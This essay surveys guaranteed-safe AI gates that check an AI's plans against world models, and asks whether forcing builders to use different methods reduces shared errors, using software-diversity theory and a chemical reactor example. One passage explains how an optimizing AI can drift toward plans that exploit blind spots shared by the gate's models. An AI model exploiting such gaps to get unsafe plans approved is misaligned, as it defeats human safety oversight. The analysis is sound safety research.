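# Forcing diversity in world models: whether different formalisms, data, abstraction levels and information barriers reduce shared errors

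## World models, shared errors and four ways to force difference

In AI safety, a world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions change the world. Before the AI carries out a plan, a program can use the model to predict the outcome and block the plan if that outcome breaks a safety rule. This check is only as reliable as the model, and models are often wrong. One precaution is to have several builders (people, teams or AI systems) each model the same thing, and to allow a plan only if it is safe according to every model. This fails when the builders all make the same mistake. Software engineers have worried about the same problem in programs since the 1970s, and much of their argument is about whether to keep the builders apart and let them choose their own methods, or to require them to work in different ways.

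### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the gate idea. It defines and argues for "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches to AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers who find no failures have not shown that none exist. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. Aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet a stricter standard, and Dalrymple and colleagues want powerful AI systems to meet one at least as strict, backed by a quantitative guarantee.

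Their design has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In their notation, a world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Using a set lets the builder record ignorance as well as chance. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the AI's rule for acting) and a model *m*, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*). This formula evaluates the policy against *m*, not against the actual world.

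Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible sources of a world model by how much safety each would give. The lowest levels are no model at all (level 0) and a trained black-box simulator (level 1). Above these are machine-learned causal models tested against human-made models (level 2), causal models fully audited by human experts (level 3), and models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physics (level 4). Level 5 replaces the model with a requirement of safety in every possible world. Engineers can write a good model by hand for something like an aircraft controller, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that handwritten models of economies, ecosystems or people will be accurate enough. One of their suggestions is to have large language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code with random choices in it. They name predictive accuracy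 as a main difficulty with this approach. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still described verifiable world models as "challenging to construct".

### A correct proof about the wrong reactor

Suppose an AI proposes plans for controlling a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat. Each plan sets how fast to feed in the raw material and how much cold water to run through a jacket around the vessel. The contents must stay below 70 °C, because a hotter reaction goes faster and can release heat faster than the water removes it.

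Suppose a plan would release 400 kilowatts of heat. The builder of the world model assumes that the jacket removes 10 kilowatts for every degree by which the contents are warmer than the 25 °C water. On that assumption the contents settle at 25 + 400/10 = 65 °C, and the verifier proves the plan safe. But scale has built up inside the jacket, which now removes only 8 kilowatts per degree. The contents actually reach 25 + 400/8 = 75 °C, or higher because the extra warmth speeds up the reaction, and the vessel overheats even though the proof contains no mistakes.

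*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that a proof relative to a model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* emphasizes that even with good laws of physics and chemistry, a prover would need accurate data about initial conditions, such as the state of the jacket.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a fair but partial answer. Any safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can inspect them. The builder can also include a margin for error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, we can have a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^*n* in a plan proved safe over *n* steps. With ε at one in a thousand, that bound falls to about 37 per cent over a thousand steps. Someone also has to estimate ε, and a builder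 who has never thought about scale in the jacket will leave it out of that estimate as well as the model.

They also recommend monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup when observations contradict the model. For the reactor, that means a thermometer and an emergency shutdown, which any well-run plant already has. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that monitors, planners and recovery mechanisms may depend on the same sensors or internal states and so fail together.

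Using a verifier therefore shifts trust to whoever wrote the model and the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann likewise writes that, when proof is done at scale, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme has given up on early international agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers, but it is still paying for tools that let fleets of AI agents write formal models and proofs, and it lists industrial process control as a possible application.

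AI systems can already build passable world models, but those models can run and still be wrong, which should worry anyone relying on them. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five language models wrote 135 world models of games, and 134 passed an audit of whether they ran properly. Only 28 of those 134 had exactly the same structure as the reference model, and the most common fault was extra structure. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested language models on writing mechanical simulations. Averaged over the eight best open-weight systems, 9.9 per cent of tasks yielded no working simulation, while 17.1 per cent yielded one that ran but had the physics or the geometry wrong.

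Asking the builder to check its own work may not help. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes a case similar to the reactor, in which an AI agent modelled gas depositing on a surface and left out the factor that makes the process self-limiting. The output looked plausible, and each time the researchers challenged it, the agent gave a more elaborate argument for the same wrong equation. This is a single episode, but it is a good argument for using a second builder.

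### Several builders, one target

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a guarantee to rest on a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and they discuss learning such a distribution from data. They suggest that a driverless car's backup system could have its own world model with weaker assumptions. They also give the standard arithmetic of redundancy, in which two components that each fail at most once in *n* times, and fail independently, fail together at most once in *n*² times. Their examples are a car's different sensors and a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. They don't ask separate builders to model the same system in parallel. A distribution that one learning process draws from one body of data is no substitute, because if the data all come from the years when the jacket was clean, every model in the distribution may represent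 the jacket as clean.

Parallel building comes from software. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for the British nuclear industry, trace the idea to the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis in the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write programs for the same job without talking to each other, and a simple mechanism, such as a vote, settles the output when the programs disagree. Littlewood and Strigini were most concerned with a plant protection system in which two versions read the sensors and either can order a shutdown, so a needed shutdown fails to happen only if both versions miss it.

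The same reasoning applies directly to world models. Suppose two builders each model the reactor's temperature and use an all-must-approve rule, so a plan passes only if both models class it as safe. An overheating plan then gets through only if there is a coincident failure, meaning that both models are wrong in the same situation. If each model misses one overheating plan in a hundred and their errors are independent, both will miss one in ten thousand. If their errors are positively correlated, coincident failures will be more frequent. How much more frequent depends on whether the two builders find the same situations hard, which reliability theorists express through "difficulty functions" and their covariance.

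AI systems that build world models probably share some errors. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), agents fitted models of physical systems to experimental data. On one task, eight runs from three different language models set a mass between 1.04 and 1.06 per cent too low. Their worst error was 1.86 times the measurement noise on the data they had fitted, and about 12 times the noise on a fresh experiment. Comparing the eight fitted models with one another would not have revealed the shared error.

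World models differ from software in a way that limits how far results about programs carry over. Programs can be checked against a written specification, and testers often have a reference answer as well. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) could count the failures of 48 AI-written programs on a million random inputs because they had an oracle, a trusted source of correct outputs. A world model has to match the real world. Nobody can look up the right temperature for a plan that no plant has ever tried, and the plans that matter most are the ones no one would try on purpose. The builders also have no common specification to misread. They share the textbook, the plant records and the habits of the trade, where errors are harder to see than an ambiguous clause in a document.

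Every model of the reactor will be off by some fraction of a degree, so a world model can't be judged simply right or wrong, as a program usually can. An error of three degrees is harmless when the prediction is 50 °C and may be fatal when it is 69 °C, so a failure has to mean a wrong verdict on a plan. Wrong verdicts come in two kinds. A dangerous error lets an unsafe plan through, as happened with the clean-jacket model. A false alarm blocks a safe plan. If the builder had assumed 8 kilowatts per degree when the jacket still removed 10, the model would have predicted 75 °C for the same plan and the gate would have blocked it unnecessarily.

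Littlewood and Strigini note that a designer can make a checker over-strict, which leaves fewer failures undetected but sets off more false alarms. Under the all-must-approve rule, a false alarm from either model stops a plan, so each added model causes some good plans to be rejected. Disagreement between models is therefore a poor measure of protection. Two models can disagree about dozens of harmless plans because one is more pessimistic than the other, and still share every dangerous error.

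### Four instructions

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish diversity in how people work, in what they produce, in the faults the products contain, and in when the products fail. Only diversity in when products fail gives protection, but a project manager controls only how people work. With unforced diversity, the manager separates the builders and lets them choose their own methods. With forced diversity, the manager prescribes differences. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, calls these random and enforced diversity. According to the National Academies, the US nuclear regulator accepted digital systems that do the same job but come from different vendors, which is close to unforced diversity, while a Canadian draft guide recognised functional diversity, in which the channels work on different principles, without making it compulsory.

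For world models, four instructions are the natural candidates. Here is what each could mean for builders A and B and their reactor.

**A different formalism.** The formalism is the mathematical language of the model. Ammann lists differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets, probabilistic graphical models and hybrid automata among those already in use. Builder A writes differential equations for the heat in the vessel and the amount of unreacted material. Builder B writes a hybrid automaton, which has modes such as "normal cooling", "weak cooling" and "runaway", a simple law for the temperature within each, and rules for switching between them. Having to list the modes may lead B to ask how a reactor gets into weak cooling. A's equations represent the jacket as a constant, so they don't prompt that question.

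**Different data.** A fits the model to the plant's operating logs. B is allowed to use only laboratory measurements of the reaction's heat and the manufacturer's test figures for the jacket. The manufacturer tested a new jacket, so only recent logs would show the effect of the scale. The instruction therefore helps if A has recent logs. If A's logs come from the plant's first months, both data sets contain the same 10 kilowatts per degree despite their different origins.

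**A different abstraction level** means keeping more or less detail in the model. A treats the contents as perfectly stirred, with one temperature throughout. B divides the vessel into a few dozen cells and tracks the heat flowing between them, so B can find a hot spot beside the feed pipe that A's model cannot represent. B's model is slower and has more numbers that could be wrong.

**An information barrier** can be weak or strong. In the weak form, B never sees A's equations, code or results. In the strong form, the manager also withholds from one of them a source that both would otherwise use, such as the design memorandum in which an engineer wrote down the figure for the jacket. The weak form stops the builders from copying each other, but only the strong form can keep both from copying the same mistake from a third party.

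A manager can combine the four methods, though they overlap. For example, a model with many cells needs different data from a model with one temperature, and usually a different formalism too. Littlewood and Strigini caution that the benefits may not add together, because the first instruction may already make the two builders' problems as different as they can be.

People hold roughly four views on whether to require model builders to work differently. Some would require it, because separate builders who approach the same problem in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. Others reply that builders make the same mistakes anyway, because changing the language or method doesn't remove what makes a case hard or a requirement ambiguous. A third group would separate the builders but let them choose their methods, so that nobody has to use an inferior or unfamiliar tool for the sake of variety.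 The last group would spend the whole budget on one good model and check it as thoroughly as possible.

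## The case for requiring builders to work differently

The argument for forcing diversity starts from a proof that builders' versions will tend to fail in the same situations even if nothing one builder does can affect another. The proof also identifies the cause of these shared failures, which requiring different methods might remove.

### Why separate builders fail together

Some early advocates of writing several versions of a program claimed that teams who worked separately would produce programs that failed independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, showed that working separately doesn't guarantee independent failures, and the next year Knight and Leveson published an experiment that contradicted the claim.

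The memorandum treats hiring a team to write a program as a random draw from the programs that everyone who might take on the job would write. Any particular program either always works or always fails in a given situation, but the manager doesn't know which program the team will write.

Some fraction of those programs would fail in any given situation, *x*. Eckhardt and Lee call this fraction, θ(*x*), the intensity of coincident errors. Later writers call θ the difficulty function, since a situation in which many people's programs fail is difficult in the ordinary sense. A second random draw decides which situation comes up next. Common situations come up more often, so they count for more in the averages below. The derivation then takes four steps.

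1. Draw one program and one situation. The program fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ(*x*) over all situations. This is the failure probability of a typical single version.
2. Draw two programs separately and hold the situation fixed at *x*. Each fails with probability θ(*x*), and because the draws are separate, both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
3. Let the situation vary again. Both programs now fail with probability E[θ²], the average of the squares.
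4. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging this for θ gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what the result would be if the versions failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between situations. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same in every situation that can occur. Two separately built versions therefore fail independently, on average, only if all situations are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought "unlikely to hold in most applications".

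Programs that fail independently in each situation can still fail dependently overall. Eckhardt and Lee compare them to two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 that independence would give. Neither coin affects the other, but their results are dependent because both are tossed under the same condition.

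Hardware behaves the same way. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one pump fails to start, that is evidence of harsh conditions, so the other is more likely to have failed too. If θ is the probability that a pump fails under given conditions, learning that the first pump has failed raises the second's probability of failure from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. In the extreme case, every pump fails under one set of conditions in ten and none fails under the other nine. Both pumps then fail together one time in ten, as often as a single pump would fail, so the second pump adds no protection.

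The derivation doesn't rely on anything specific to programs, so it applies to world models too. It assumes that versions are drawn separately, that situations are drawn at random, and that success and failure are clearly distinguished. A world model succeeds when its verdict on a plan is right and fails when its verdict is wrong.

The effect can be large even when no input is very hard. Eckhardt and Lee made up an example in which every programmer correctly handles the same 99 per cent or so of inputs, and no input defeats more than a tenth of the programmers. The average program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. A majority-voting system would need seventeen versions to fail less than once in a billion runs, compared with five if the versions failed independently. If we apply the same figures to two versions that must both approve, they fail together about six times in a million runs. If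 they failed independently, the rate would be four in a hundred million, about 145 times lower.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this theory, works through an even smaller case with five situations and four possible programs. Six in ten teams would write a program that fails in the same two situations. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. Both programs in a pair fail with probability 0.0037, compared with 0.000034 if their failures were independent, so adding a second team removes only about a third of the failures.

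These are averages over all the pairs that the process might produce. Two particular versions can easily have no failures in common. Eckhardt and Lee point out that this wouldn't contradict their theorem, just as two heads in two tosses don't show that a coin is biased. But a manager who has not yet commissioned the models can only go by the average, and on average a pair fails together more often than it would if the failures were independent.

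### Two processes and the covariance

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when the teams work under different sets of instructions, which they call methodologies. People who follow methodology A are likely to write different programs from people who follow methodology B, so each methodology has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. A situation that is hard under one methodology can be easy under the other.

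The derivation goes as before, with one change. In a fixed situation *x*, a version from A and a version from B both fail with probability θA(*x*) × θB(*x*). Averaging over situations gives

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When the two processes are the same, the covariance becomes the variance, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions from different processes may fail together less often than independent versions would. They would never fail together if, in every situation, at least one of the two processes always produced a version that worked.

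To see how this could work for the reactor, consider only plans that would overheat the vessel, so that a failure means a dangerous error. Suppose half of these plans are slow drifts, in which the contents get a little warmer each day as the jacket loses cooling power, and half are fast transients, in which a surge of feed releases too much heat within minutes. Process A requires builders to fit their models to months of hourly plant records, which show drifts well but smooth over anything quick. Process B requires them to use second-by-second laboratory measurements, which show surges well but cover no more than a day. The probabilities below are invented.

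| Unsafe plan | Share | A misses it | B misses it | Two A models miss it | An A and a B model miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 50% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Fast transient | 50% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average | | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 0.0050 | 0.0001 |

Models from process A and process B each miss about 5 per cent of unsafe plans, so neither process is better on its own. If models failed independently, two would both miss a given unsafe plan with probability 0.0505² = 0.00255. Two A models both miss it with probability 0.0050, about twice as often, because both are weak on transients. An A model and a B model both miss only one unsafe plan in 10,000, which is 1/50 of the rate for two A models and about 1/25 of the rate expected if failures were independent.

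The benefit of forcing diversity depends on how similar the builders' choices would otherwise have been. The factor of 50 assumes that they would all have picked A. If each had tossed a coin between A and B, a quarter of the pairs would be two A models, a quarter two B models, and half one of each. The average pair would then miss about one plan in 400, and forcing diversity would reduce misses by a factor of about 25.

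One general result needs no invented numbers. The product of two numbers is never greater than the average of their squares. Applying this in every situation gives

E[θA × θB] ≤ ½ E[θA²] + ½ E[θB²]

The left side is the chance that an A version and a B version fail together. The right side is the average of the same chance for two A versions and for two B versions. So a manager who can't tell whether two As or two Bs would be better does at least as well on average by taking one of each, and strictly better if the two difficulty functions differ. Littlewood and Miller extend the idea to larger systems that work as long as one version works. If the manager has no reason to prefer one process to another, the best design uses all of them and spreads the versions across them as evenly as possible. With five versions and three processes, AABBC is better than AAABC.

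The all-must-approve rule is such a system, since one model that spots the danger is enough to stop the plan. Majority voting has no such guarantee. Littlewood and colleagues report that one can construct cases where three versions from three equally reliable processes do worse in a two-out-of-three vote than three versions from one process, which do worse than three copies of the same program. If unanimity blocks too many plans and the gate is relaxed to two approvals out of three, this argument for mixing processes no longer holds.

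### When a mixed pair is no better

Negative covariance is possible. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from experimental data and found it positive for Knight and Leveson's programs but negative for programs from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived, and they see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project. The practical hope is that different processes will make the covariance less positive.

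Some situations may be hard whatever process a builder follows, which is a reason for caution. Suppose an impurity in the feed can set off a side reaction that gives off extra heat. Neither the textbook nor the plant's records mention it, and nine in ten builders leave it out of their models under either process. Suppose also that this reaction accounts for 2 per cent of unsafe plans, with the rest split evenly between drifts and transients as before.

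| | Without the side reaction | With the side reaction |
|---|---|---|
| One model misses the plan | 0.0505 | 0.0675 |
| Two models miss it, if independent | 0.0026 | 0.0046 |
| Two A models miss it | 0.0050 | 0.0211 |
| An A and a B model miss it | 0.0001 | 0.0163 |

Forcing removes 98 per cent of the coincident failures without the side reaction, but only 23 per cent with it. Almost all of the mixed pair's 0.0163 comes from multiplying the 2 per cent of plans by the 0.81 chance that both builders leave the reaction out. The side reaction also makes the covariance between A and B positive, although the two processes still have opposite strengths on the other 98 per cent of plans.

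Adding builders reduces shared misses only slowly. Ten models, in any mixture of A and B, would all miss the same unsafe plan about 7 times in 1,000, roughly a tenth as often as a single model. If their failures were independent, all ten would miss it about 2 times in a trillion. Someone who tested the processes only on drifts and transients would have good evidence that they complement each other, but would be badly wrong about the pair overall.

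The side reaction is consistent with the theory's assumptions. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, explain that builders with similar schooling and the same reference books may have the same "mental blind spots" even when they work in complete isolation. In the formulas, a shared blind spot is a group of situations in which both difficulty functions are high. A forced difference therefore helps only if it changes which situations are difficult. Having one builder use a different programming language probably wouldn't lead anyone to think of the impurity, but having one review past accidents at similar plants might.

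Eckhardt and Lee assume that situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution. This is reasonable for a program that processes sensor readings, but a gate that uses world models receives plans from an AI that is pursuing a goal. If plans that exploit the side reaction are more productive, an AI searching for the best plan that passes the gate will propose them more often, even if it does not intend to defeat the check. Suppose their share of unsafe plans grows from 2 to 20 per cent. Two A models then miss the same plan with probability 0.166, and an A and a B model with probability 0.162. Forcing diversity now gains almost nothing, although the models and the processes have not changed. An estimate of covariance from test plans may therefore be too low for the plans that a capable AI will submit.

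A second difficulty is that the other process may be worse. Littlewood and colleagues warn managers not to choose process B just because its difficulty function is very different from A's. Suppose B is a clumsy method whose builders miss drifts with probability 0.5 and transients with probability 0.2. B is weakest where A is strongest, so the covariance between their difficulty functions is negative. But the two models in a mixed pair both miss a plan with probability 0.010, twice the probability for two A models, because B misses a fifth of the transients and a second A model would miss only a tenth. Low correlation does not help if one of the models is bad enough, so the joint failure probability is the measure that matters.

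Two processes that are each worse than both A and B can still make a better pair than any combination of A and B if they differ enough from each other. Ranking processes individually and picking the top two can miss that pair.

A manager who knew the difficulty functions could easily pair a process that is strong on drifts with an equally good one that is strong on transients. According to Littlewood and colleagues, people seldom know the strengths of different methods well enough to do this. When they do know something, it is usually which mistakes a method makes more likely, not how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. Combinations of methods are harder to choose between, because knowing how two programming languages differ and how two ways of testing differ does not tell the manager how the four possible processes compare.

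Measuring a difficulty function requires many separately built versions of the same program, which was infeasible when human teams wrote every program. AI systems can produce these versions easily, but the reactor has no oracle like the one Ron and colleagues had. If hundreds of models all left out the side reaction, comparing them would not show that these plans are difficult.

### Forcing as insurance against a bad process

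So the averages favour forcing when the processes are about equally good, but the manager generally doesn't know whether they are. Any one project can also differ greatly from the average. Two versions that each fail once in 10,000 situations might fail together once in ten million, or they might fail together whenever either one fails. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) look for something a manager can rely on at the start of a project even if forcing does nothing to separate the versions' faults.

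They change the question from how often the average pair fails to how likely the project is to deliver a pair that is not good enough. Suppose the reactor's owner requires that the gate let through no more than one unsafe plan in a thousand. Let *q*A be the probability that process A produces a model that breaks this limit, and *q*B the same for process B. The probabilities used so far were of a model failing on a plan.

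Under the all-must-approve rule, a pair of models is never less reliable than its better member, so it can break the limit only if both models do. If the two projects are independent, the pair breaks the limit with probability at most *q*A × *q*B. The probability may be lower because two poor models may miss different plans and still make an adequate pair. A second independent builder is therefore valuable. If each project has a 68 per cent chance of meeting the limit, at least one of the two meets it about 90 per cent of the time.

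Now let A be the better process and write *q*A = *k* × *q*B, with *k* between 0 and 1. A *k* of 0.1 means that A is ten times less likely than B to produce a poor model. With one model from each process, the chance of an inadequate pair is at most

*q*A × *q*B = *k* × *q*B²

Suppose instead that the builders choose for themselves, and that each picks A with probability α. A builder then produces a poor model with probability α*k* *q*B + (1 − α)*q*B, and the worst case for the pair is the square of that:

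*q*B² × (α*k* + 1 − α)²

Forcing gives the lower worst case whenever *k* is smaller than (α*k* + 1 − α)². Taking square roots and rearranging, this happens whenever

α < 1/(1 + √*k*)

If *k* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.76, so leaving builders free to choose is the better policy only if they pick the better process more than 76% of the time. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two processes in this case, but the formula is clear.) The threshold is 0.5 when the processes are equally good and 0.91 when A is a hundred times better.

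To put figures on it, suppose half of all B models break the owner's limit, but only one A model in twenty does.

| Chance that a free builder picks A | Worst-case chance of an inadequate pair, free choice | Same, one A and one B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 0.76 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Surprisingly, the threshold rises as B gets worse. Forcing requires somebody to use the bad process, but it also guarantees that somebody uses the good one. Free builders may both pick B, and when B is terrible, even a small chance of that dominates the calculation. Forcing therefore protects against a process that turns out badly on a particular job, which is fairly common in engineering.

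The theorem holds even if different formalisms or data make no difference to which plans are hard, because its worst case already assumes that whenever the better model of a pair misses an unsafe plan, the other misses it too. If forcing does reduce shared errors, the actual result is better than the bound.

Popov and colleagues describe the disadvantage of forcing, where there is one, as comparatively moderate, which is fair for a range of cases but not all of them. For a given α, the forced pair's worst case is at most 1/(4α(1 − α)) times the free pair's. At α = 0.7 it is at most 19 per cent higher, whatever the two processes are like. At α = 0.9 it can be 2.8 times as high, and at α = 0.99 about 25 times. The possible benefit of forcing has no limit, because it keeps growing as *k* approaches zero. Forcing is a robust policy for a manager who doesn't know how builders would choose, but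 much less so when builders are very good at choosing.

The theorem also assumes that free builders choose independently. That may hold for two human teams, but two copies of the same language model may well choose alike. If they always make the same choice, the free pair is two A models with probability α and two B models otherwise. The threshold then becomes 1/(1 + *k*), which is 0.91 for *k* = 0.1 instead of 0.76. These builders therefore have to choose correctly more often to justify leaving them free.

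### What the theorem needs

The theorem depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the system works whenever one version works, as it does under the all-must-approve rule. The second is that the two projects are independent, so that knowing the quality of one model gives no information about the quality of the other. Popov and colleagues find independence a reasonable assumption when a customer buys products from separate vendors with separate histories, or when a manager isolates the teams carefully. Even then, they say, it holds only relative to the high-level requirements that both teams receive.

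For world models, plant records and textbooks serve as those requirements. If the builders share a wrong figure for the jacket, both models may break the limit together, and multiplying *q*A by *q*B underestimates the probability of that happening. The theorem guarantees less when the barrier between the builders is weaker.

The theorem can be true and still not help. The side reaction accounts for 2 per cent of unsafe plans, so any model that leaves it out misses all of those plans and breaks the one-in-a-thousand limit by a wide margin. Nine builders in ten leave it out under either process, so *q*A and *q*B are both at least 0.9. The pair is then inadequate at least 81 per cent of the time, whether or not the manager forces the builders to use different processes. Forcing them to do so protects against picking the worse process, but that doesn't help when both processes have the same gap.

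The theorem also leaves out false alarms. Suppose each A model blocks 2 per cent of safe plans and each B model blocks 10 per cent. A gate with two A models blocks between 2 and 4 per cent of safe plans, and a gate with one of each blocks between 10 and 12 per cent, depending on how often the two models block the same plans. The owner of a reactor might accept the higher rate to avoid an explosion, but an operator who loses about one safe plan in ten has a reason to start overriding the gate.

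Finally, the theorem compares two upper bounds, and the real probabilities can lie well below either. A forced pair with the lower bound might still be worse than a free pair whose errors happened to overlap little. When Popov and colleagues applied the theorem to contest programs in C and Pascal, the bounds favoured forcing by a factor of 1.80, but the observed advantage was 1.43. They say that existing models can't predict the actual effects of forcing.

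This matters most in a case that the theorem leaves open, where the manager has strong evidence about which process is better. The worst case for two A models is then *k* times that of a mixed pair, so in the table above they are ten times safer by that measure. But two A models also share all of A's weak spots, and a B model might catch the errors there. Popov and colleagues call this a dilemma and don't resolve it, concluding only that the answer depends on whether the same frequent situations are hard for both processes.

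## The case that builders make the same errors anyway

If the same situations were hard under every process, a second process would add little, and the dilemma that Popov and colleagues leave open would mostly disappear. Sceptics about forced diversity think this is usually the case. In their view, most errors come from the problem itself and from the brief, meaning everything that all the builders receive or already know (the requirements, the plant records, the textbook). An instruction about method changes how a builder works out an answer and writes it down, but the worst mistakes come earlier, when the builder decides which facts matter. One such mistake is overlooking the reactor's side reaction, which most builders do under either process.

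We can put this view into the formulas from the previous section. Split each difficulty function into a part *c* that is the same under both processes and a part that depends on the process:

θA(*x*) = *c*(*x*) + *a*(*x*)

θB(*x*) = *c*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)

If the three parts are uncorrelated across situations, then

P(two A versions both fail) = (E[θA])² + Var(*c*) + Var(*a*)

P(an A and a B version both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Var(*c*)

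Using one version from each process removes Var(*a*), but Var(*c*) remains whatever methods the manager specifies. The sceptics claim that Var(*c*) is by far the larger, and only experiments can show whether they are right.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* discusses the best-known of these experiments, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986. Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for the "launch interceptor" problem, deciding from a set of radar points whether to launch against an incoming missile. They worked without contact with one another and from the same six-page specification, which let them choose their own algorithms.

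Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program so that the tests wouldn't weed out shared faults. They then ran every program on the same million inputs, generated to resemble real use. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

The programs were individually reliable. The average one failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs and the worst on 0.9 per cent, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post, calculates that independent programs would have done so on about 127. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the failures weren't independent, at the 99 per cent confidence level, and didn't claim that several versions are useless.

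The details of the shared failures support the sceptics. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart. One Irvine student had more than ten years of professional programming experience and one Virginia student had none, yet faults in their programs caused correlated failures.

Two programs could also fail together without containing the same mistake. Many of the faults looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code, yet the same inputs exposed them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) built a formal model to explain this and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

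### Would a better method have removed the shared faults?

Algirdas Avizienis and several of his former students dismissed the 1986 programs as the casual work of classroom programmers and conjectured that a rigorous process would have caught most of the faults before acceptance. They pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. Among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

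Knight and Leveson replied that this was a count of faults. A voting system breaks down when programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA group hadn't published failure rates for its six programs. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and set out the algorithms in detail, so the programs differed mainly in things like how their procedures passed data to each other. If that is right, requiring six languages varied the syntax but did little to vary how the programs worked, because the specification had already settled most of that.

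Four universities had written 20 programs for NASA by a method close to UCLA's, which made the programs a better comparison. A group led by Eckhardt, whose theorem predicts dependent failures, ran them on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. The group included one of Knight and Leveson's critics.

This refutes the claim that a better method had already solved the problem, but it doesn't show that no method could. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, cite later work by Cai and others, who found that better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures can drastically reduce coincident failures. That is evidence that shared errors aren't inevitable, but it gives little support to forcing diversity. Better training and specifications shrink *c* by improving what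 the builders have in common, and a manager can make these improvements without asking any two builders to work differently.

### Thirty times worse, sixty-four times better

People often cite the 1986 experiment as proof that writing several versions of a program is pointless. Popov and colleagues used its published numbers to pair every Virginia program with every Irvine program, for a total of 162 pairs. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same input, as under an all-must-approve rule.

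The Virginia programs failed on average 4.33 times in 10,000 inputs and the Irvine programs 8.37 times. If the failures were independent, both programs in a mixed pair would fail together about 3.6 times in ten million inputs. The observed average was 109 times in ten million, about 30 times as often. The covariance accounts for about 97 per cent of these joint failures, as the sceptics would expect. But a single program failed on average 7.02 times in 10,000, so the average pair still failed 64 times less often than the average program.

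Neither ratio predicts how often other pairs of programs would fail together. Suppose both universities made their programs a hundred times more reliable. If a pair always failed 30 times as often as independence implies, it would fail on about one input in a billion. If a pair were always 64 times more reliable than one version, it would fail on about one in ten million. The two ratios can't both be constant, and Popov and colleagues know of no theory that would justify assuming either is.

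The averages also hide how uneven the pairs were.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| At least one program never failed | 72 |
| Both failed at times, but never on the same input | 54 |
| Both failed on the same input at least once | 36 |

All the joint failures came from 36 pairs, 40% of those in which both programs had faults. The shared difficulty was therefore large on average, but most pairs never failed together. Anyone who commissions a single pair of world models faces similar variation and won't know whether their pair is one that fails together.

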